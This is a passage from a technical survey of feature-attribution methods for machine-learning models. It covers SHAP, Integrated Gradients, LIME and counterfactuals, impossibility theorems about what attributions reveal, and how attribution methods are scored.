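Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every subset of features, which means 1,024 subsets for ten features and is infeasible for the pixels of an image. Kernel SHAP, an approximation by Lundberg and Lee, evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee also reported user studies in which SHAP agreed with human intuition better than rival methods did, but this is evidence that its explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful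 to the model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the whole output of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched from their baseline values to their actual values. The second switch always raises the output from 0 to 1, so each feature gets 1/2. The example comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

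### The axioms

An attribution method $\Phi$ is complete if its scores add up to the difference from the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

It is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, need only a special case. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then the score for feature $j$ has to be the score that $f_j$ would get on its own. Combined with completeness, this leaves no freedom for such models:

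$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

Sundararajan and colleagues also required implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same outputs for every input get the same scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without this axiom, the scores may carry information about the architecture. Layer-wise relevance propagation violates it, which is why it gave different answers for the two ways of building $\min(x, 1)$. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy the axiom, so they cannot reveal anything about how a network arrives at its output, such as the fact that the toy network's hidden layer contains the patient's age.

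Supporters of each method have argued that a set of axioms singles it out. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the user has chosen how to remove features, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: they sum to the output, they give missing features a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The argument for Integrated Gradients was weaker. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that only methods that integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input could satisfy their axioms, citing a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, because costs never fall when demand rises, but a network's output can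 fall when a feature increases. They restored the result by adding the axiom that a function which never decreases must not produce negative scores.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the axioms are too restrictive. They proved that, under a mild continuity condition, any method that is complete and linear, and gives zero to features that don't affect the model's output, must equal the gradient times $(x - x')$ plus a remainder when the model is smooth. The remainder is at most proportional to the model's curvature times the number of features. They suggest that such methods may therefore share the faults of gradient times input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector. But the bound allows a large remainder for an image with 150,000 input values, and where a function bends sharply, the attributions can differ completely from the gradient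 times $(x - x')$, as in the saturation example.

### Two models with the same scores

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but many different models can have the same attributions. For example, $x_1 x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ both output 1 at the input $(1, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$, and Integrated Gradients assigns $1/2$ to each feature in both models.

For the product, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ along the straight line. The integral of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so each feature gets 0.5. SHAP also gives each feature 0.5, because the product stays at 0 until the second feature is added, and each feature is added second in half of the orders. For the average, the gradient with respect to each feature is 1/2 everywhere, so both methods again give each feature 0.5.

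If we now set $x_1$ to 0, the product falls to 0, but the average falls only to 0.5. If the features were two symptoms, the product would raise an alarm only when both were present, while the average would count each separately. A doctor couldn't use the scores to find out how the prediction would change if the first symptom turned out to be a recording error.

### Choosing the baseline and the path

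For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image as the baseline, because it contains no objects and most classifiers give it a score near zero. A score near zero is not enough by itself, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would include artefacts of the alteration. For text they recommended a vector of zeros, which does not correspond to any word.

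With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel, so Integrated Gradients assigns a blackbird's black pixels a score of zero even if the network recognizes the bird by its colour. Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies, including averaging over a black and a white baseline, over training images, or over random noise. Each remedy changes the quantity that the scores divide up, $f(x) - f(x')$, and therefore what the scores explain.

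Even with a fixed baseline, the attributions can depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose the model is $x_1 x_2$, and we raise $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and then do the same with $x_2$. The output changes only while $x_2$ rises, so $x_2$ gets the full score of 1. If we raise $x_2$ first, $x_1$ gets the full score instead. The attributions add up to the same total for every path, so changing the path can only shift credit between features. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the path doesn't affect the attributions.

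Several recent methods use an image generator to bend the path, so that the images along it look more realistic than a photograph fading in from black. Their developers have reported large gains over the black baseline. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) pointed out that these methods also change the baseline, because the generator starts from noise instead of black. To separate the effects of the two changes, they tested two generators on three image collections and two classifiers. They used up to nine quality measures for each combination, which gave 48 comparisons for each generator in each row of the table below.

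| Change | Flow-matching generator: better / no clear difference / worse | Diffusion generator: better / no clear difference / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each image's noise baseline but straighten the path | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| With straight paths, shuffle the noise baselines among the images | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Replace the generator with one random noise image and a straight path | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

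Straightening the diffusion generator's paths helped a great deal. For the flow-matching generator, wins and losses were closer to even, and nearly half of the 13 losses came from a single measure. Neither generator did as well as plain random noise, which takes almost no computation to produce. Kavak and Wachinger also compared two methods that use the same amount of computation. Averaging over 16 noise baselines with straight paths beat averaging over 16 random paths from one noise baseline in 40 of 48 comparisons and lost in one. Averaging over noise baselines also ranked first among fifteen methods on seven of the nine measures.

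This is good evidence that the baseline matters more than the path and that the gains came mostly from no longer using a black baseline. It is weaker evidence that noise is the right baseline, because five of the nine measures replace pixels with the average colour of the training images and measure how the output changes. Noise centred on mid-grey is probably closer to that colour than black is, which may explain part of its advantage. The study also left out methods that route the path through the latent space of an autoencoder.

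### The impossibility theorem

People usually want to learn from an attribution what would happen if a feature changed, not only how a difference is divided among features. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for patients' survival. A loan applicant might similarly read a positive score for income as advice to earn more.

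Bilodeau and colleagues treat such readings as a hypothesis test. The user picks an input $x$, a feature $j$ and a radius $\delta$, and has two hypotheses about how the output behaves while $x_j$ stays within $\delta$ of its current value. For the loan applicant, the null hypothesis might be that the output rises with $x_j$, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule $h$, which returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

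$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f))$$

$\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ contains the models for which the null hypothesis is true, and $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ those for which the alternative is true. A rule's specificity is its lowest probability, across the models in $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$, of correctly keeping the null hypothesis. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability, across the models in $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$, of correctly rejecting it. A perfect rule scores 1 on both, and a coin flip scores 0.5 on both. For any rule that ignores the attribution, the two scores add up to 1.

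The theorem (Theorem 3.3) rests on two assumptions:

- There is room to move $x_j$ by $\delta$ in either direction, and the baseline puts some probability on values outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow either hypothesis inside the range and continue in straight pieces outside it. Fairly small ReLU networks can do this when the hypothesized behaviour is itself made of straight pieces.

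Under these assumptions, every complete and linear method and every rule $h$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{Spec} \leq 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

so the user has no guarantee of doing better than by guessing.

The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near $x$ but have the same score. In an example with the applicant at $x_j = 0$, the baseline at 1 and $\delta = 0.5$, both models ignore all other features. Model A outputs $x_j$ up to 0.5 and then falls linearly to 0 at 1. Model B outputs the negative of model A. By completeness and linearity, the score of $x_j$ is the output at 0 minus the output at 1, which is $0 - 0 = 0$ for both models. Yet near the applicant, model A's output increases with $x_j$ while model B's decreases. To give both models some other score $\phi$, we change the slope of the segment between 0.5 and 1 in each model so that it reaches $-\phi$ at 1.

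The rule $h$ receives the same score for both models, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $p$. The specificity is then at most $1 - p$ and the sensitivity at most $p$, so their sum cannot exceed 1. The reverse problem also arises, because tilting the outer piece of a single model can give it any score without changing its behaviour near the applicant.

Attributions can mislead in the same way when the function is smooth. Suppose $f(x) = x^2 - x$ and $x = 1$, with baseline values of 0.8 and −0.8 equally likely. The output is 0 at $x = 1$, and −0.16 and 1.44 at the baseline values, which average 0.64. Integrated Gradients and SHAP therefore both give an attribution of $0 - 0.64 = -0.64$. But the slope at $x = 1$ is $2x - 1 = 1$, so the output rises with $x$ there. The negative attribution correctly reflects that the output is lower than the baseline average, but someone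 who lowers $x$ slightly to raise the output will reduce it instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues used the family $ax^n - x$, which includes this function, to show that the failures also occur outside the worst case. They drew $a$ from a standard normal distribution and proved that the attribution and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time, for any baseline whose average of $X^n$ lies between 1/2 and 1. With $n = 2$ and the baseline above, the signs disagree when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.78, or about 31% of the time.

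### Where the plain gradient succeeds

The gradient does not use a baseline and depends only on the model's behavior near $x$. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a task in which the user must tell whether a model's output changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ or by more than $\delta\varepsilon$ when $x_j$ moves by up to $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the model is nearly linear over that range and the gradient gives its slope, so a rule that uses the gradient has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. By Theorem 3.3, no rule that uses Integrated Gradients or SHAP is guaranteed to beat random guessing at the same task.

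The proof chooses the radius $\delta$ after fixing the model, and no single radius works for every differentiable model. For example, a model can be steep just beyond $x$ but have a gradient of 0 at $x$, as a constant model does. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) similarly proved in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that a gradient narrows down what a model may predict elsewhere if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change, but not if only the slope itself is limited.

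### Results on trained networks

Training might never produce models like A and B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli*, and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. For images, they examined a sample of 10 pixels.

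To determine the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each example, with the chosen feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them. In the recourse task, the user has to tell whether the average output is higher for the upward shifts or the downward ones. In the spurious-feature task, the user has to tell whether the output varies more across the copies than it does for 80% of a comparison sample. The recourse rule predicted a higher output for upward shifts when the score exceeded a threshold. The spurious-feature rule used the absolute value of the score. They tried 40 thresholds for each rule.

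SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model around the input) did much better than guessing on some tasks but no better on others. On the images, every method performed about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for a local slope to describe them well.

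Some of these failures probably have a simpler cause than the theorem. For a linear model, the score is $w_j$ times the feature's distance from the baseline, so its sign depends on which side of the baseline the feature lies. A patient with a temperature of 36 degrees gets a score of $2 \times (36 - 37) = -2$ from the temperature network, although its output rises with temperature. The recourse rule would be wrong about every patient whose temperature is below average. Dividing the score by $x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]$ would recover the slope exactly. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients did worse with the average as its baseline than with every feature at its minimum, since no feature can lie below its minimum. The rule matches how others use the scores, so the experiments are a fair test of current practice, but interpreting the scores more carefully could have given better results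 on the simpler networks.

The image results also concern what happens when a single pixel becomes 10% brighter, which few people want to know. Viewers look for regions on a map. The SHAP software for images blocks out groups of pixels, so it was not measuring the effect of one pixel.

### How far the theorem reaches

Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would be a different kind of result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a result of that kind, with a computer-checked version in Lean. It shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If two features are nearly interchangeable,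 one training run may produce a network that relies mostly on the first, and another run may produce one that relies mostly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network then has to change between them.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a worst-case result for a rich class of models. It shows that the class contains two models that a user cannot distinguish from their scores, but it does not establish how often training produces such models. The evidence on frequency comes from the polynomial family, where a quarter of the signs are wrong, and from the experiments, which cover only small networks. The theorem does not apply when the user knows that the model is linear, because the scores and the baseline then determine every weight except those of features exactly at the baseline average.

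Between linear models and arbitrary networks, whether an explanation is informative depends on what the user already knows about the model. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that was still possible given the model's output at $x$. They proved that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth. The SHAP values at $x$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x$. A tree with no depth limit can fit any finite set of other points using regions too small to contain a point that shares a feature value with $x$, so its predictions at those other points don't constrain its SHAP values. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ regions, so it cannot fit every such set this way.

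The negative half of this result is more useful than the positive half, because an explanation counts as informative if it excludes some behaviour somewhere, possibly only in a tiny neighbourhood of $x$. This is far less than an applicant needs to know what to change. The negative half applies even to sums of trees that each use one feature. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution at $x$ exactly for these models, but that gives no information about the contribution at neighbouring values.

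An attribution can still be a useful lead. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a target, several atoms got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. They then inspected the network and found that its architecture failed to combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

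### Querying the model directly

To find out what happens when a feature changes, one can change the feature and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues did this with 20 runs per feature to establish the ground truth in their experiments. Their SHAP scores for the tabular data were a less accurate guide to the effect of changing a feature, even though they used 100 background samples and 500 subsets of features, which can require up to 50,000 runs per example.

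They also worked out how many runs such a test needs. Suppose the output (measured from its current value) either stays at 0 while the feature increases by up to $\delta$, or reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range. Suppose also that the output can never change by more than $L$ times the change in the feature. The test runs the model at $n$ random points in the range and reports a dependence if any output is above 0. It never raises a false alarm. If the output does reach $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must stay above 0 for a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side, so each random point has a chance of $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of revealing it:

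$$\mathrm{Spec} = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, the chance of detecting the dependence is 40% per point and 92% over five runs. If the response is at the edge of the range, only one side of it counts, and the test needs eleven runs to pass 90%. Theorem 3.3 still holds when every model in the class obeys a limit like $L$, so the limit does not explain why the test succeeds where attributions fail.

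The user has to specify the feature, the range and the size of change that matters, which an attribution method never requires. Much of the vagueness in interpreting attributions comes from skipping this step. The guarantee also requires knowing $L$, which is difficult for a large network.

The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features must change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the chance per point falls to $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000, and 90% sensitivity takes about 22,000 runs. If the response lies in a corner of the range, it takes about 22 million. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no other way of choosing the queries can avoid this exponential growth without using some knowledge of the model's structure. An auditor who suspects a watermark can supply such knowledge by removing all ten pixels at once.

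## Local surrogate models and counterfactual inputs

Someone who doesn't know which feature of an input matters can change many features at random, run the model each time and look for a pattern in the outputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) finds the pattern by fitting a simple model, the local surrogate, to those outputs. A counterfactual explanation is a single changed input that gets a different output. Neither method needs weights or gradients, so both work on any model that accepts queries.

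### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe an input by parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph (superpixels). A vector $z'$ of ones and zeros records which parts are present. To explain the output for an input $x$, LIME takes four steps:

1. It switches off random parts of $x$, typically several thousand times. A switched-off word disappears, and a switched-off patch turns grey.
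2. It runs the model $f$ on each altered input $z$.
3. It gives each altered input a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that shrinks with its distance $D$ from $x$.
4. It fits a linear model $g$ with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients to the weighted results. These coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

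Here $G$ is the class of allowed surrogates, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ parts. An exact solution would take too long, so LIME first picks $K$ parts with the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. Kernel SHAP runs a similar regression with different weights.

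Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The words LIME weighted most heavily for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation pointed to a fault that the accuracy figure did not show and that word counts could confirm.

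A linear surrogate cannot represent how words change each other's meaning. Suppose a model scores "not bad" at 1, "bad" at −1, and both "not" and an empty text at 0. If these four inputs are weighted equally, the best linear fit gives "not" a coefficient of 1 and "bad" a coefficient of 0, although deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the score from 1 to 0. The surrogate accounts for only half the variance of the four outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be too nonlinear for a linear fit even near $x$, and suggested reporting how well the surrogate fits its samples. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists variants that use decision trees or forests, which can capture such interactions but are harder to read. Changing the surrogate does not help if the input is divided into parts that don't match what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs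 "retro" responds to the tint of the whole image, which switching patches on and off cannot reveal.

### How large the neighbourhood is

Sarpong and Commey count the distribution of the samples among the choices that define an attribution, because it determines what "local" means. Take $f(x) = x^3 - x$ at $x = 0$, with samples spread evenly from $-w$ to $w$ and equally weighted. The slope of the best-fitting line is

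$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{w^4/5 - w^2/3}{w^2/3} = \frac{3w^2}{5} - 1$$

For small $w$ the slope is close to −1, the gradient at 0. It rises to 0 at about $w = 1.29$, where the feature looks irrelevant, and to 1.4 at $w = 2$. All three slopes are correct for their neighbourhoods, since raising $x$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.375, but raising it from 0 to 2 increases the output by 6. A coefficient of 1.4 means little to a reader who doesn't know $w$. The quality of the fit gives little warning either, because the line at $w = 2$ accounts for 64% of the variance even though its slope has the wrong sign for small changes from 0.

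Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what LIME's standard software computes for tables of numbers. It divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each feature of a sample is in the same bin as in $x$, and the sample's weight depends only on how many features are not. With the default kernel width they give, $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features, a sample with every feature in a different bin still gets a weight of $e^{-2/3}$, or about 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample with every feature in the same bin, so the default explanation is hardly local. When they varied the width for a model trained on wine data, one of the surrogate's coefficients changed sign.

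For a linear model, each of these coefficients is the model's weight $\lambda$ multiplied by the average difference between the mean of $x$'s bin and the means of the other bins, so even in this simple case it is not a slope. If the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A value just above 0 then has a coefficient of $\lambda(10 + 5 - 5)/3$, or about $3.3\lambda$, and a value just below 0 has one of about $-3.3\lambda$. With five bins, both values lie in the middle bin and have a coefficient of 0. The coefficient correctly compares one bin with the rest, but a user who reads it as the effect of a small increase in $x$ will often be wrong.

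A surrogate can also fit worst at the point it is meant to explain. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small network to separate two crescents of points and fitted a logistic surrogate around each of 50 points near the boundary. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within 0.3 of the explained point, where only 4.3% of the samples fell. At the explained points, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. The gap would probably be smaller away from the boundary, or if the surrogates had weighted nearby samples more heavily, as LIME does.

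### Samples unlike the training data

Like marginal SHAP, LIME runs the network on inputs unlike its training data, such as a photograph covered in grey patches, and fits the surrogate to the outputs.

LIME samples each feature of tabular data independently, which ignores correlations between features. In a breast-cancer dataset, mean radius and mean perimeter have a correlation of 0.998. When Burger varied them independently, 66% of the samples landed where real data are sparse, compared with 12% when the random noise preserved the correlation. For two features with a correlation of 0.31, about 7% landed there whether or not the noise preserved the correlation. But preserving correlations does not prevent impossible values. Many people in census data have zero capital gains and zero capital losses, and symmetric noise makes at least one of these values negative three times out of four. In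 Burger's census experiment, about 73% of the samples broke a physical constraint, whether or not the noise preserved correlations. Samples drawn as whole records from the nearest real neighbours broke none.

Burger also ran LIME's own sampler on a random forest for 250 census records, using a different set of features. Few of the samples were impossible, but a detector flagged 35.9% as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real held-out records. On real neighbours of the explained record, LIME's surrogate had a mean squared error of 0.017, while a surrogate fitted to resampled neighbours had an error of 0.006. The two samplers differ in several ways, including how widely they spread their samples, so unrealistic samples may account for only part of the difference in error. The mismatch between samples and real inputs also matters for audits, because someone can build a model that behaves differently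 on the two.

How an image is divided into parts determines what LIME can find. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME to a ResNet-50 that classifies scanned documents. Many documents in the collection carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier research had found that classifiers use these codes. When the parts were boxes around printed text, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. When the parts were superpixels made by the common SLIC algorithm, the code made the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. The superpixels had merged the small code with the background around it. In tests on the wider set of documents, blacking out parts in order of rank, starting with the highest, reduced the classifier's confidence fastest when the parts were text boxes, which supports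 the text-box ranking.

### Variation between runs

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. According to *Green LIME* (2025), this is the most frequent criticism of the method. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients for tabular data converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, so taking more samples fixes this problem. The number needed depends heavily on how many parts the input is divided into. Telnoff and colleagues found a rank correlation between repeated runs of 0.98 for a grid of 16 squares, 0.93 for text boxes, 0.79 for SLIC and 0.43 for Quickshift, another superpixel algorithm. But the surrogates fitted poorly in every case, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance they account for) between 0.22 and 0.57. Quickshift gave the least repeatable explanations, yet its surrogates fitted better than those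 for SLIC.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran several explanation methods 50 times per input on four tabular datasets and counted how many of the top features had clearly distinct scores. For random forests and support vector machines, LIME did as well as SHAP on at most 36% of the inputs in any dataset. These models are not neural networks, but LIME's sampling does not depend on the type of model.

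More realistic samples do not make the explanation more repeatable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares plain masking with two variants that fill the masked areas with plausible content. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, agreement between the rankings (where 1 is complete agreement) was 0.889 for plain masking and 0.852 and 0.723 for the variants. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a larger drop. In six of twelve combinations of classifier and dataset, standard LIME returned the same top features on every run. With a sampler that follows the rules of network traffic, the overlap between runs in those six cases averaged 0.575.

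Conversely, an unstable explanation may fit well. In Burger's census experiment, redrawing the neighbours from the same pool changed the top feature in 8% of cases, and shuffling columns to break the correlations changed it in 16 to 20%. The error on real neighbours stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 throughout. Several linear models can approximate the same network about equally well but rank its features differently, so the ranking is less informative about the network than the fit would lead a reader to expect.

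### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different for the model to decide otherwise. If $c(x)$ is the class that the model assigns to $x$, the ideal counterfactual is $x + v$, where $v$ solves

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x + v) \neq c(x)$$

Suppose the temperature network from earlier sounds an alarm when its output reaches 8. A patient with $t = 3$ and $a = 5$ has an output of 6, and the nearest input that sets off the alarm is $t = 4$, $a = 5$, which correctly leaves age unchanged. Anyone can confirm with a single query that this input sets off the alarm, but they can't confirm a LIME coefficient that way. However, a search that stops at the first input that sets off the alarm might return $t = 4.5$, $a = 2$, which wrongly suggests that age matters.

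Günther and colleagues proved that a nearest counterfactual is informative even about an arbitrary differentiable model, because every input closer to the original keeps the original class, whereas a counterfactual that may not be the nearest shows only the class of that one point. A flexible enough model could assign any class to other inputs. Practical algorithms search heuristically and don't guarantee that they will find the nearest counterfactual. Their results become informative if the user also knows the counterfactual's score and a limit on how fast scores can change. For example, if the score is 1 above the threshold and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, every input within 0.5 of the counterfactual gets the same class.

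The nearest counterfactual depends on the distance measure, for example on how many euros of income equal one year of employment. For image classifiers, the nearest input of another class usually differs from the original by too little for people to notice, so some methods search the latent space of an image generator instead. Heuristic searches can also return different answers on each run. In Conti and colleagues' comparison, the feature rankings that DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, produced for random forests were no more stable than random scores on 34 to 96% of the inputs, depending on the dataset.

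### Robustness against recourse

People who receive an unfavourable decision often want recourse, meaning a change they can make that would improve the decision. They might also expect explanations to be robust, meaning that similar people get similar explanations. LIME is often not robust. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) perturbed 180 sentences and found that LIME's top word for the language model BERT changed in 74% of cases, compared with 59% for a method that leaves out one word at a time. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no method can both provide recourse and be robust.

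In their setting, a user at $x$ can move a distance of at most $\delta$ and wants a gain of at least $\tau$. Let $T(x)$ be the set of reachable points that give this gain. An attribution method $\varphi$ is recourse sensitive if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x)$$

Recourse sensitivity is a lenient requirement, since the attribution may have any length and may point towards any useful change. An attribution method $\varphi$ is robust if it is continuous, so that a small enough change in the input $x$ never makes the attribution jump. If there is room to move further than $\delta$ along some line, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust. This holds for every measure of gain that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the input changes,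 apart from trivial cases where users always or never get what they want.

The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows why. Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change $x$ by up to 2. Increasing $x$ works when $x \geq -0.75$, and decreasing it works when $x \leq 0.75$. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though both directions would work.

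Every method must either be discontinuous somewhere or sometimes fail to provide recourse. SmoothGrad is always continuous, but for this function it returns $2x$, which is 0 at $x = 0$ and so gives a user there no direction to move. The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse, but it is to the right for a user at 0.01 and to the left for a user at −0.01. In two dimensions, if the model rejects everyone inside a circle, the shortest way out can reverse direction after a tiny step near the centre. Fokkema and colleagues also built a checker for profile pictures that scores the squared difference in brightness between person and background. For one rejected picture, the maps from LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods were all flat, although darkening the background would have been enough to get the picture accepted.

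The definition treats an attribution as a direction in which to change the input. Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores do not reliably give that direction even for a linear model, so the theorem adds little to the case against using them for recourse. The theorem matters more for counterfactuals, which are meant to recommend a change. If the recommendation changes abruptly between two similar inputs, that is not necessarily an error, because both recommendations can be true of the model.

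The theorem guarantees only that problematic models exist, but Fokkema and colleagues expect most non-trivial models to have this problem somewhere. They would put recourse first and keep robustness where possible. One option is to accept jumps in the recommended counterfactual at points where two counterfactuals are equally near. Such points are rare in the mathematical sense, but near them, a small change in the input can lead to very different advice. Another option is to use only simple models. If the set of accepted inputs is convex, the nearest counterfactual is always unique and changes continuously with the input. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding one squared feature can break it.

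They find it more promising to change what the explanation must provide. It could use more abstract features in which the model is linear. For $x^2$, the advice "increase the square of $x$" is the same everywhere, though the user still has to work out which way to move. Alternatively, the explanation could list every direction that works. A user at 0 would then learn that both directions help, and a user at 0.8 would learn that only moving right does. A direction would still be dropped from the list once it was out of reach, but neighbouring users near 0 would no longer receive opposite advice.

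## How attribution methods are scored

Ordinary networks have no ground truth for attributions, so developers usually support an attribution method with a score. Most scores are calculated by changing something, such as the highlighted pixels or the training data, and measuring the effect. Each score rests on its own assumptions, and several groups have tested the scores themselves.

### Deletion and insertion

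A deletion test replaces pixels with an uninformative value, starting with those with the highest attribution, and records the class score after each step. If the attribution map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, ran both tests on ResNet-50 with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Two of their six methods, occlusion and RISE, do not use gradients. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records how far the class score falls. RISE averages many random masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high.

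| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.499 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.165 |
| LRP | 0.440 | 0.076 |
| Occlusion | 0.255 | 0.107 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.237 | 0.062 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.168 | 0.104 |

The two best methods on insertion are the two worst on deletion, and Integrated Gradients is best on deletion but second to last on insertion. Vandersmissen and Oramas suspect this is because the maps differ in sparsity. Gradient-based maps scatter their high scores over isolated pixels. Deleting those pixels probably damages the whole picture, while inserting them on a blank image shows nothing recognizable. A coarse map inserts a whole patch of the pictured animal at once. The curves therefore depend partly on a map's shape, regardless of whether it highlights the right things.

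### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, scores an explanation that names a set of features $r$, such as a few words of a review, with two related measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

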